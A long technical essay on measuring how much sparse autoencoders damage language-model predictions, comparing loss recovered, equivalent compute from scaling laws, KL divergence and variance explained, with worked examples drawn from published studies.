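The 82.4% isn't comparable with an SAE's score, because that version of the model uses every piece at every position and so gains no sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the range from 8% to 27% with the GPT-4 SAE's 10%, the only other such figure they knew of in April 2026. They consider their result favourable because they replaced the whole model apart from its embeddings, while Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer.

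But their model was much weaker, and in a weaker model a given loss increase corresponds to a smaller loss of training compute. An increase of 0.13 nats left their model with 27% of its compute. In the example with a clean loss of 2.00, the same increase would leave 10% or 5%, depending on the fit. So it is hard to say which method would do better on the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the comparison assumes both original models were about equally close to the best split between parameters and data.

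Using a training curve can also make the simplified model look better than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. A checkpoint from halfway through training comes before this drop, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose developers planned to train it for half as long. The original model therefore reaches any given loss later in training than a separately trained model would, which makes the percentage higher.

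### Comparing with smaller models

The comparison can also use finished models from the same family. EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same data, so Pythia-410M took about 15% of the compute of Pythia-2.8B. If the smaller model's loss is 0.3 nats higher, as assumed earlier, then the Gated SAE that raised the larger model's loss by 0.35 nats has an equivalent compute of a little under 15%. Most families contain only a few sizes, so a researcher usually has to interpolate between them.

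Because the amount of data is the same, this comparison really measures equivalent parameters, or how small a model could be and still reach L_SAE on the original training data. In the scaling law, only the size term changes:

A/N′^α = A/N^α + (L_SAE − L_clean)

The irreducible loss, E, cancels, but the conversion still requires an estimate of how much of the loss comes from the model's size. In the worked example, this size term is 0.140 nats with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.094 nats with the refit. Adding the loss increase of 0.11 nats to the size term is equivalent to shrinking the model to 18% of its original parameters with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 11% with the refit.

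That model also uses 18% or 11% of the original compute, since it trains on the same number of tokens. These figures are higher than the 14% and 7% for equivalent compute because training a small model on all the data takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss. The difference is large enough that a paper should specify which version it reports.

### How much compute do most SAEs keep?

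Lucius Bushnaq, first author of the parameter-decomposition paper, had earlier guessed in a forum discussion that most SAEs keep between 1% and 10% of the original model's compute, or even less. He was extrapolating from Chinchilla scaling curves and said he had found most papers' scores hard to convert. The best reported result he knew of was the GPT-4 SAE's 10%. He would have been quite surprised if anyone had reached 50% on a model that wasn't tiny.

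The range of 1% to 10% equivalent compute looks plausible for a strong model. With a clean loss of 2.00 nats, it corresponds to a loss increase of 0.09 to 0.23 nats using the refit constants, or 0.13 to 0.32 using the original ones. Several of the residual-stream SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues list raise the loss by amounts in or above these ranges. But nobody seems to have tested the guess systematically, and Bushnaq and colleagues cite only one published figure for an SAE, the 10% from Gao and colleagues.

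The guess also covers only one SAE at one layer. Researchers tracing a computation through a model need SAEs at several layers, and the loss increases may accumulate. If two SAEs in the worked example each added 0.11 nats, and the increases summed, the equivalent compute would fall to 3% with the original constants and to about 1% with the refit.

### The irreducible loss is hard to pin down

The conversion depends heavily on E, which nobody can measure directly. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03. Moving E by up to one standard error in either direction, with g unchanged, puts the 7% in the worked example anywhere from 5% to 10%.

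In practice, E and g don't vary independently. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the data constrain E only weakly and that the other constants shift to compensate for errors in it. The refit's larger E lowers the equivalent compute, but its larger g partly offsets this. With the refit's E and Hoffmann and colleagues' g, the equivalent compute would be 5% instead of 7%.

The same paper also gives a way to fit the law without estimating E at the same time. The method fits the difference in loss between pairs of models, so E cancels. In each pair, one model has a lower loss and at least as much data and compute as the other. On one dataset, this reduced the law's error in predicting much larger training runs from 2.46% to 0.79%. Converting an SAE's loss increase to compute still requires a value for E, but a researcher could first use this method to get better estimates of the other constants.

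The uncertainty grows as models improve, because L_clean gets closer to E. Suppose the original model's loss is 1.90 nats instead of 2.00, and the SAE again adds 0.11. The original constants now give 6% of the original training compute and the refit gives 0.9%, a sevenfold difference, compared with twofold in the first example. If the original model's loss is below 1.82 nats, the refit gives no answer, because the loss is already below the refit's value of E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes a related limit on scaling laws. With a large enough compute budget, the predicted loss is almost entirely E, so every way of training the model looks equally good.

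Extrapolation adds further error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' form of the law predicts losses less well as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widens. The SAE comparison is with smaller models, which are easier to train and measure, but a frontier model is itself far beyond the scale of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Using measured losses from the same model family avoids most of these difficulties, because finding where a curve crosses L_SAE doesn't require knowing where it would eventually level out.

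### Different text and tokens

A scaling law also applies only to text and tokens like those it was fitted to. A model's loss per token depends on its tokenizer, because longer tokens are harder to predict, and on the text, because some text is more predictable. E may also depend on the type of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines E as the entropy of the process that produced the data, yet reports a higher value for diffusion language models, which generate text differently from ordinary ones.

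The Pythia SAE shows how much this can matter. Pythia-2.8B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, for which the two fits predict losses of 2.17 and 2.20 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured 1.97, so E is probably lower for their text and tokens. With the published constants, the SAE's loss increase of 0.35 nats converts to an equivalent compute of 0.5% under the original fit and 0.1% under the refit. Lowering E until each fit predicts the measured 1.97 raises both figures to about 3%.

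That is still well below the nearly 15% from the comparison with Pythia-410M. This is partly because Pythia-410M trained on far more data than is efficient for its size, so a model with a better balance of size and data could reach the same loss with less compute. The assumed gap of 0.3 nats between the two Pythia models may also be too large, since both fits predict about 0.24. Whatever the exact figure, taking E from another group's data made the SAE look 5 to 20 times worse.

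Converting losses from nats per token to nats per byte would correct for token length but not for how predictable the text is. It is safest to compare all the models on the same text, with the same tokenizer and context length.

### Models that lie off the curve

The formula assumes that the original model used its training compute efficiently, but many developers don't aim for the lowest loss possible with their training budget. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of running a model to the cost of training it, and looks for the cheapest way to reach a given loss. If a model will have many users, training a smaller one for longer costs less overall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter for this reason.

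The refit predicts a loss of 2.02 nats for a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A larger model could reach that loss with only 18% of the compute. If we use the efficient curve to convert an SAE's loss into compute, but then divide by the compute the developers actually spent, even a perfect SAE that adds no loss would score 18%.

The formula above avoids this by taking both amounts of compute from the curve. It divides the least compute that reaches L_SAE by the least compute that reaches L_clean, so a perfect SAE scores 100% however the developers trained the model. If an SAE added 0.11 nats to the hypothetical model's loss, the formula would give 9%. The choice matters less for Pythia-2.8B because, according to the refit, an efficient model would need 79% of Pythia's actual compute to reach the same loss.

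A model's own training curve can give yet another answer. For Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a loss increase from 2.71 to 2.84 nats corresponds to recovering 27% of the training compute, whereas both sets of published constants give about 46% for the same increase. Differences in text and tokens could explain this, as could heavy overtraining. Late in a long run, a small model needs much more training to reduce its loss slightly, so even a slight increase in loss corresponds to a much earlier checkpoint.

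Some models don't fit on such a curve. Google trained Gemma-2-2B to imitate a larger model's predictions, which changes how much it learns from each token. Chat models get further training that changes the kind of text they produce, which can raise their loss on ordinary web text without making them less capable. A researcher could test the SAE on the model from before chat training, but the SAE may behave differently there. Comparing the chat model with smaller chat models from the same developer would be more direct, if they all had the same kind of further training.

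### Cost and comparisons between sites

Arthur Conmy raised two objections when Leo Gao suggested the measure in the forum discussion of Gated SAEs. The first was that it takes extra compute, because the result depends on the properties of smaller language models as well as on the SAE. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the one under study, and that many model families already include them. This answer works well for Pythia or for a company with its own series of models, but less well for an outside researcher studying a model with no smaller models in its family.

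Conmy's second objection was that the measure doesn't transfer between sites, because SAEs do much less damage at some sites than at others. Suppose deleting one MLP's output raises the loss of the model in the worked example from 2.00 to 2.045 nats, and an SAE there raises it to 2.03. On the refit, the SAE's equivalent compute is 43%, far better than the 7% for the residual-stream SAE. But the model would keep 29% even with the MLP's output deleted, so the 43% is much less impressive than it seems.

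Gao answered that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that the compute figure could be rescaled for each site, much as loss recovered rescales the loss increase. For example, one could report the SAE's overhead (here about 2.3-fold) next to the overhead from deleting the layer (about 3.4-fold). This comparison seems informative at an MLP or attention output, but in the residual stream one would again have to choose which ablation to use.

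Conmy had also described the measure as a useful but computationally demanding alternative to loss recovered, rather than a replacement. That seems right for routine comparisons of SAEs at one site, because the conversion never changes how loss increase ranks them. It therefore adds nothing when the aim is only to choose the better of two designs.

### Equal losses, different abilities

A model with an SAE spliced in and a smaller model can have the same average loss but make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than the original does at every position. Another matches the original on 99 tokens out of 100, but gives the correct token about one sixty-thousandth of the original probability on the remaining one. Both have a loss 0.11 nats higher than the original's, so they have the same equivalent compute. The first would probably seem almost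 unchanged to a user, while the second might no longer be able to handle a whole subject or language.

An ordinary smaller model usually has less rare knowledge and does worse on hard problems. An SAE's errors depend on which directions it failed to learn, so they may follow a different pattern. The SAE might preserve a difficult ability that no model trained with a tenth of the compute would have, or damage an easy one that every such model has. "A tenth of GPT-4's compute" therefore describes only how well GPT-4 predicts text with the SAE in place, and the spliced model may not be able to do the same things as a model trained with that much compute.

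Reading a simplified model's output gives some idea of how much the simplification damaged it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared passages generated by their original and simplified models and judged them similar in most cases, even though the simplified versions recovered only 8% to 27% of the compute. However, the original model had only 67 million parameters, so it had few advanced abilities to lose.

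## Is the loss increase due to missing information?

Missing information explains only part of the loss increase. Loss recovered, the plain loss increase and equivalent compute all depend on L_SAE, which can be high because the SAE dropped something the model needed or because the information reaches the later layers in the wrong form. As an extreme case of the latter, suppose an evaluator multiplied every activation vector by −1. No information would be lost, since a second multiplication would restore the original vectors, but the model's predictions would probably be ruined.

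Real SAEs seem to have a milder version of this problem. Small corrections to their output, which can't add information about the text, remove a noticeable part of the loss increase. It is still unclear how much of the rest is due to missing information.

### Random errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He ran the model with each activation x replaced by its reconstruction x̂, and again with x replaced by a random vector at the same distance from x. If only the size of an error mattered, the two substitutions would do about equal damage.

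The SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than the random vector did. KL divergence compares all of the model's next-token probabilities before and after the substitution. It was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstruction as with the random vector, depending on the layer, and the loss increase was 2 to 4 times as high. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

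Gurnee ruled out shrinkage, the tendency of SAE reconstructions to be shorter than the original vectors, as an explanation for the gap. When he kept the original direction and changed only the length to match the SAE's, KL divergence was almost zero. He also ruled out errors building up over many positions, because the gap persisted when he replaced the vector at a single token. The harm varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions about as harmful as a typical random vector and many others far worse.

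He also suggested that the random vectors might be an unfair comparison. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and the later layers may hardly use some of them. Suppose they don't use half. Half of a random error's squared length would then lie in directions that don't matter, while an SAE's error might lie entirely in directions that do. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, so the SAE's error would produce twice as much of it for this reason alone. On the same simple model, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the later layers not to use between 55% and 78% of the dimensions.

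Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the test with more realistic random errors. They moved x along the difference between two activations from unrelated tokens. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of real features, so the error falls in directions the model uses. They also tried differences between artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones, meaning their coordinates vary together in the same way.

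With these baselines, the average KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's. At layer 6 the two were nearly the same across a range of SAE L0 values, but the match varied considerably at other layers. Later work sometimes describes the effect as having disappeared, which slightly overstates these results. Both experiments also used GPT-2 small. Another researcher's partial check, on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, found at least one site where random errors did more damage than the SAE.

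SAE errors therefore look less strange than they first did, but the comparison can't show whether information is missing. An SAE can drop a feature that was present, which removes information, or add one that was absent, which gives the later layers false information. Both errors move the activation along a feature direction, possibly by the same distance.

Some evidence suggests that later layers treat SAE-like vectors differently from real activations. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 had found plateaus around real activations, where a small change has little effect on later layers, as if the model corrected small errors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports no such plateaus around artificial activations assembled from SAE latents. An SAE's reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so the model may be worse at correcting the reconstruction's errors.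 This evidence is only suggestive, because a reconstruction combines latents that fired on a real activation, so the model may respond to it differently.

### Splitting the error in two

A different approach is to examine the error vector itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear regression to find the matrix B that best predicts an SAE's error from its input:

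error = x − x̂

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

Features the SAE hasn't learned should mostly end up in the linear part of the error. If the SAE has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A matrix can estimate this from x, provided the feature's direction doesn't overlap too much with others. Other mistakes, such as the wrong latent firing, depend on thresholds and on competition between latents, so a matrix can't predict them well.

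Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the linearly predictable part of the error accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance. Shrinkage would also make the error linearly predictable, but the predicted error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

In the middle layers, SAEs with more latents had less linear error at the same L0, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that wider SAEs learn features that narrower ones miss, and that the nonlinear error has another cause. The abstract of another version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a category of "introduced error", which would come from the SAE itself rather than from features it missed.

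To see how much each part affects the loss, Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each restoration on a scale without zero ablation:

share recovered = (L_SAE − L_restored) / (L_SAE − L_clean)

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error each recovered loss roughly in proportion to their size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected. In one of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two parts were almost equal in size. If that SAE had introduced all of the nonlinear error itself, a large share of the loss increase would not have come from missing features.

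But the nature of the nonlinear part is uncertain. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of this SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small.

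They also tried a slower method of choosing which latents to use for each activation, keeping the decoder fixed. It lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a poor choice of latents is probably not the main cause of that error. The nonlinear error might instead reflect structure in the model's activations that can't be written as a sparse sum of directions. In that case it would be missing information after all, which a standard SAE can't represent.

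### Adapting the model to its SAE

If part of the problem is a mismatch between the reconstruction and the layers that receive it, changing those layers should help. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, the study that closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap, did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

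If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the rank is 16, A is 2,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 2,000. Together they have 64,000 trainable numbers, compared with 4 million in W. The SAE also stays frozen, and training adjusts only A and B to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's.

For the Gemma 2 SAEs, the adapted layers all came after the SAE, so they received only its reconstructions. The 30% to 55% improvement therefore came from making better use of the information still in those reconstructions.

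The SAE may still have failed to capture some of what was behind that 30% to 55%. Suppose earlier layers recognise the token "Paris" and add a feature for French cities, and the SAE keeps "Paris" but drops the feature. The adapted layers could learn to recompute the feature from "Paris". In that case the reconstruction kept the information about the text but lost the result of a computation, and a researcher studying the SAE's latents would not find the French-city feature among them. The improvement therefore combines a better fit between the reconstruction and later layers with lost computation that the adapters have relearned.

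Some details suggest that the adapters make a fairly simple correction. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Most of the gain came from changes of about 0.01 to 1 nat spread over many tokens, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens. The activations in later layers also moved slightly closer to those of the original model, so the adapters don't seem to have found a completely different way to produce the same predictions. However, a single layer could relearn many associations like the one between Paris and France.

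Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried a much more limited correction. He left the model and the SAE alone and passed the reconstruction through a low-rank linear map before it reached the next layer:

y = x̂ + UVx̂

V measures the reconstruction along a few directions, and U adds a vector for each of them. The map could still relearn associations, for instance by adding the French-city direction whenever the Paris direction is present, but only a few. Even so, it achieved about 60% of the loss reduction that Karvonen got by fine-tuning the SAE itself.

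Fine-tuning closed between 20% and 50% of the loss gap, depending on the SAE. If a linear map achieved 60% of that reduction for each SAE, it would remove between 12% and 30% of the loss increase without adding any information. This is a rough estimate, because Karvonen tested the linear map on only one SAE, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The corrections also overlapped. Adding the linear map to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned brought little further improvement, and other combinations also added little. A rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected error. Thousands of unrelated missing features would be hard to fix with such a small update, so his conclusion seems reasonable for the part of the gap that these methods close.

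The loss increase that remains after these methods does not necessarily reflect missing information. The LoRA adapters had not finished converging after 15 million tokens, and larger adapters consistently did better. More training might therefore close more of the gap, either by correcting further mismatch or by relearning more of the lost computation.

### Training the SAE on the model's predictions

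Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, address the problem by changing the training objective. They insert an end-to-end SAE into the frozen model and train it to minimise the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty. The objective has no term for reconstructing the SAE's input. A second version also penalises squared error in the activations of later layers.

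The table compares SAEs with similar sparsity at layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

| Training target | L0 | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 42.8 | 0.228 |
| The model's predictions | 39.7 | 0.099 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 0.124 |

Across a wider range of L0, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the standard SAE's loss increase. About 40 active latents per token can evidently support much better predictions than the standard SAE gives.

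One possible reason is that a standard SAE uses some of its latents for variation that hardly affects the predictions, leaving fewer for variation that does. Information would then be missing because of the training target, not the limit on active latents. Another is that an end-to-end SAE learns to output information in a form that suits the later layers.

Karvonen's fine-tuning experiment offers limited evidence on this question. He trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, these SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained on the mixture throughout. With 20, they did worse and had not finished converging. At moderate sparsity, then, fine-tuning late in training seems to provide most of the benefit of end-to-end training. But fine-tuning can change both what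 the encoder captures and how the decoder writes it, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

A small loss increase also doesn't guarantee that much of the original activation survives. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with similar loss increases, an end-to-end SAE trained only on predictions had much larger reconstruction errors at every later layer. Two such SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different latents, which suggests that many solutions give nearly the same predictions. Karvonen found that fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss as the mixture but a much larger squared error.

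Lee and Heimersheim measured how the model responds to SAE errors by moving activations progressively further along each SAE's error direction. For standard SAEs, KL divergence rose about as fast as it did for random mixtures of features. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a distance of about 50, more than half the typical distance between two real activations, and then rose sharply. End-to-end training had apparently produced errors in directions that have little effect on the model's output unless the errors are large.

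Penalising errors in later layers mostly removes the difference in path. With that penalty, later activations were about as close to the originals as with a standard SAE, and SAEs from different starting points learned similar latents. In the table, the penalty raises the loss by 0.025 nats compared with training on predictions alone. Either kind of end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

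### Several SAEs at once

Splicing in more than one SAE adds another source of mismatch, because each SAE after the first was trained on undistorted activations but receives ones that the earlier reconstructions have distorted. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports the loss of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 15 SAEs in its residual stream, each with 50 active latents per token.

| SAEs | Layers | Loss before adaptation (nats) | Loss after adaptation (nats) |
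|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 4, 8, 12, … 28 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3, 6, 9, … 30 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 2, 4, 6, … 30 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs, the model predicts worse than a table of token frequencies. The total loss increase also looks much greater than the sum of the separate increases. If we assume that the clean loss is 2.0 nats and that each SAE adds as much loss as the one at layer 16, five SAEs would bring the loss to 5.0 nats, about half the measured value. Estimates of equivalent compute that add up the loss increases from several SAEs may therefore be far too high.

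The loss doesn't rise steadily with the number of SAEs. Seven SAEs raise the loss less than five do, so their positions must matter. The set of ten includes all the layers in the set of five, yet its loss is only 0.01 nats higher. Once the predictions are this bad, further errors barely increase the loss.

Adaptation reverses most of this loss increase. With five SAEs, it lowers the loss by almost 7 nats, even though each layer with an SAE must still pass its information through 50 active latents per token. That limit therefore can't explain most of the original increase. The evidence is less direct than for a single SAE, because some of the adapted layers lie between SAEs and could learn to pass information to the next SAE in a form that its latents preserve.

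Researchers who trace a computation through several SAEs usually avoid the collapse by keeping an error node at each layer, which adds x − x̂ back to the reconstruction. This keeps the predictions intact, but the explanation then includes a vector that nobody has interpreted. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a test of a Gemma-2-2B circuit that matches a verb to its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Removing the error nodes destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in the later-middle layers brought it back completely. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate results that the model uses to build those later latents. Alternatively, the error nodes may mainly keep each layer's input close to normal, so that the later latents fire as they should.

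## Do raw loss, KL divergence, variance explained or task accuracy do better?

The raw loss increase is better to report than loss recovered, provided the original model's loss appears next to it. KL divergence is a useful addition because it detects changes in the predictions that leave the average loss unchanged. Variance explained can mislead in the same way as loss recovered, since its denominator may consist almost entirely of something easy to restore. Task accuracy tests an ability directly, but each task covers very little and the results are noisy.

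### The loss increase in nats

The loss increase can be written token by token:

L_SAE − L_clean = average of ln(p / p̂)

Here p is the probability the original model gives the true next token, and p̂ is the probability the spliced model gives it. The calculation doesn't use ablation, so the result doesn't depend on how later layers respond to zeroed activations.

Measuring the change in loss directly makes disagreements between papers easier to interpret. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Qwen3 chat models and found that SAEs on attention outputs tended to raise the loss more than those on MLP outputs or the residual stream. In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the residual-stream SAEs raised it the most. Both groups measured the change in loss directly, so the difference must come from the models, the SAEs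 or the test settings rather than an ablation baseline.

The drawback is that a figure in nats has no obvious scale. A smaller model from the same family can supply one. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active latents per token on the middle layers of several models, and they list the clean loss next to each loss increase. Their SAE raises the loss of Pythia-6.9B by 0.24 nats, from 2.97 to 3.20. The untouched Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.19 in the same evaluation. With the SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B therefore predicts this text no better than a model a fifth of its size. (These SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger public ones would probably do less damage.)

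Because it is an average, the loss increase also hides changes in the predictions that cancel out.

### KL divergence

KL divergence avoids this cancellation by comparing the whole next-token distribution before and after splicing. With P for the original model's distribution at some position and Q for the spliced model's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum is over every token t in the vocabulary, and the evaluator averages the result over positions. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

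Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5 at two positions. With the SAE in place, the true token's probability becomes 0.8 at the first position and 0.3125 at the second. The loss falls by 0.47 nats at the first and rises by 0.47 at the second, so the average loss does not change. But the KL divergence is 0.22 nats at the first position and 0.08 at the second, an average of 0.15.

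If the original model's probabilities, P, matched the true frequencies of the next token, the expected loss increase from inserting an SAE would equal the KL divergence. Both would be the average of ln(P/Q) over P, where Q is the model's probabilities with the SAE inserted. The two measures differ when the original model is wrong about the text. For example, one SAE on the last attention layer of Gemma-7B lowered the loss from 2.54 to 2.43 nats. By raw loss the SAE improved the model, but the KL divergence must be positive because the predictions changed. KL is the better measure here for anyone who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

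KL also seems safer for chat models. He and colleagues tested their SAEs on educational web text, which a chat model's later training does not prepare it to predict. An SAE error that pushed the predictions back towards ordinary web text would lower the loss, and so offset real damage elsewhere.

But KL divergence doesn't supply the missing scale. Lucius Bushnaq has objected that the same KL divergence can mean very different damage in weak and strong models. Under the refitted scaling law used earlier, a loss increase of 0.11 nats is equivalent to cutting training compute to about 61% for a model with a clean loss of 3 nats, but to only 7% for one with a clean loss of 2 nats. Because KL divergence is closely related to loss increase, a KL divergence of 0.11 nats is ambiguous in the same way.

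Some papers turn KL into a percentage, which brings the ablation baseline back. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the formula as

KL score = 1 − KL(SAE) / KL(zero ablation)

Both divergences are measured from the original model's predictions. In Gemma 2, zeroing the stream makes the model guess uniformly over V tokens, so KL(P‖uniform) is ln V − H, where H is the average entropy of the original predictions. For a well-calibrated model, H equals L_clean, so the denominator is L_zero − L_clean, as in loss recovered, and is just as inflated.

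Jin and colleagues report both percentages for SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their method adds a penalty when latents with similar directions share the work of representing one concept. They compare it with several other designs, including BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. On loss recovered, they conclude that only the Matryoshka SAEs lose performance and that the others "maintain full recovery". The KL scores, averaged over five training runs with 100 active latents per token, don't support such a sharp distinction:

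| SAE | KL score |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 96.28% |
| BatchTopK | 96.21% |
| Matryoshka | 95.97% |

The Matryoshka SAE is about 0.3 points below the best, and all three are nearly 4 points short of a perfect copy, so the differences between them are small compared with the shortfall they share.

It is hard to say how many nats those 4 points cover. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and Jin and colleagues put the spliced model's distribution first. If the original model gives two tokens 99% and 1%, and the spliced model gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.64 nats with the original first and 1.61 with the spliced model first. A KL figure is therefore ambiguous unless its direction is given. The paper also describes the score as lying between 0 and 1. The score cannot exceed 1, but an SAE that distorts the predictions more than zero ablation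 does would score below 0.

### Variance explained

Variance explained doesn't involve the model's predictions at all:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean(x)‖²)

An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0% on variance explained, which is a sensible zero point. But in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, most of the variance in the denominator lies along the single direction that massive activations create, so an SAE can get most of its score from that direction alone.

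The size of the effect can be derived in a few lines. Let T be the total variance and w the share of it along the dominant direction. The SAE's squared error also splits into a part along that direction, E₁, and a part in all the others, E₂. Then

unexplained share of all variance = (E₁ + E₂) / T

unexplained share of the other variance = E₂ / ((1 − w)T)

Delisle and Tan found that E₁ was less than 0.3% of the total error, so it can be dropped. Dividing the second line by the first leaves

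ratio ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888%, so the ratio should be about 893, and the measured ratio is 892. The SAE leaves unexplained only 0.037% of the total variance, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The cause is again an inflated denominator. Variance explained here divides by a variance that one number per token would mostly restore, much as loss recovered divides by a loss that even a table of token frequencies would mostly avoid. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a "reconstruction" consisting of the mean plus each token's position along the dominant direction would already explain 99.89% of the variance, which makes the SAE's 99.96% much less impressive.

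The table gives both versions of variance explained and the loss increase for six of the models. The last column is for SAEs trained with a correction that Delisle and Tan propose.

| Model | Variance along one direction | Variance explained | Explained outside that direction | Loss increase (nats) | Loss increase, corrected SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
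| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The correction removes the dominant direction from the activations, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the original component back before the later layers run. This cut the loss increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight models tested. These losses come from one training run per model and about 18,000 predictions, so the smallest differences may be noise.

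A breakdown by token suggests that Qwen gained so much more because removing the dominant direction freed more of its SAE's latents for other content. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one, but these tokens make up only 1% to 3% of the total. On the remaining tokens, Qwen's SAE still used 27 latents this way, compared with one to three in the other two models.

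The corrected SAE passes one extra number per token straight through, which could give it an unfair advantage. When Delisle and Tan removed one latent to compensate, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstructing the remaining variance, and three other models kept 68% to 80%. The number that passes through still needs a separate explanation, since the SAE no longer provides one.

Gemma-2-9B's SAE explains the least total variance of the nine but causes the smallest loss increase. Measuring variance outside the dominant direction is clearly more informative, but it still doesn't predict how loss increases compare across models. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B's SAE is worse than Pythia-160M's, yet it raises the loss only about half as much. Squared error weights all the remaining directions equally, although the model's later layers are more sensitive to some than to others.

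He et al. saw a similar mismatch when they raised the target number of active latents from 80 to 160. Variance explained hardly changed, while the damage to the loss generally fell. If one direction dominates Qwen3's residual stream as it does Qwen-2.5's, that could explain part of the result, but they didn't test this.

Published values of variance explained also depend on preprocessing. For several public SAE collections, Delisle and Tan computed how many times larger the unexplained share of variance becomes when the dominant direction is left out. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI rescales each token's activation before encoding it, and for one of its SAEs the ratio is 1.03 in the rescaled space and 10.9 in the original space. In Qwen Scope, dropping the 0.8% of activations with extreme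 lengths lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

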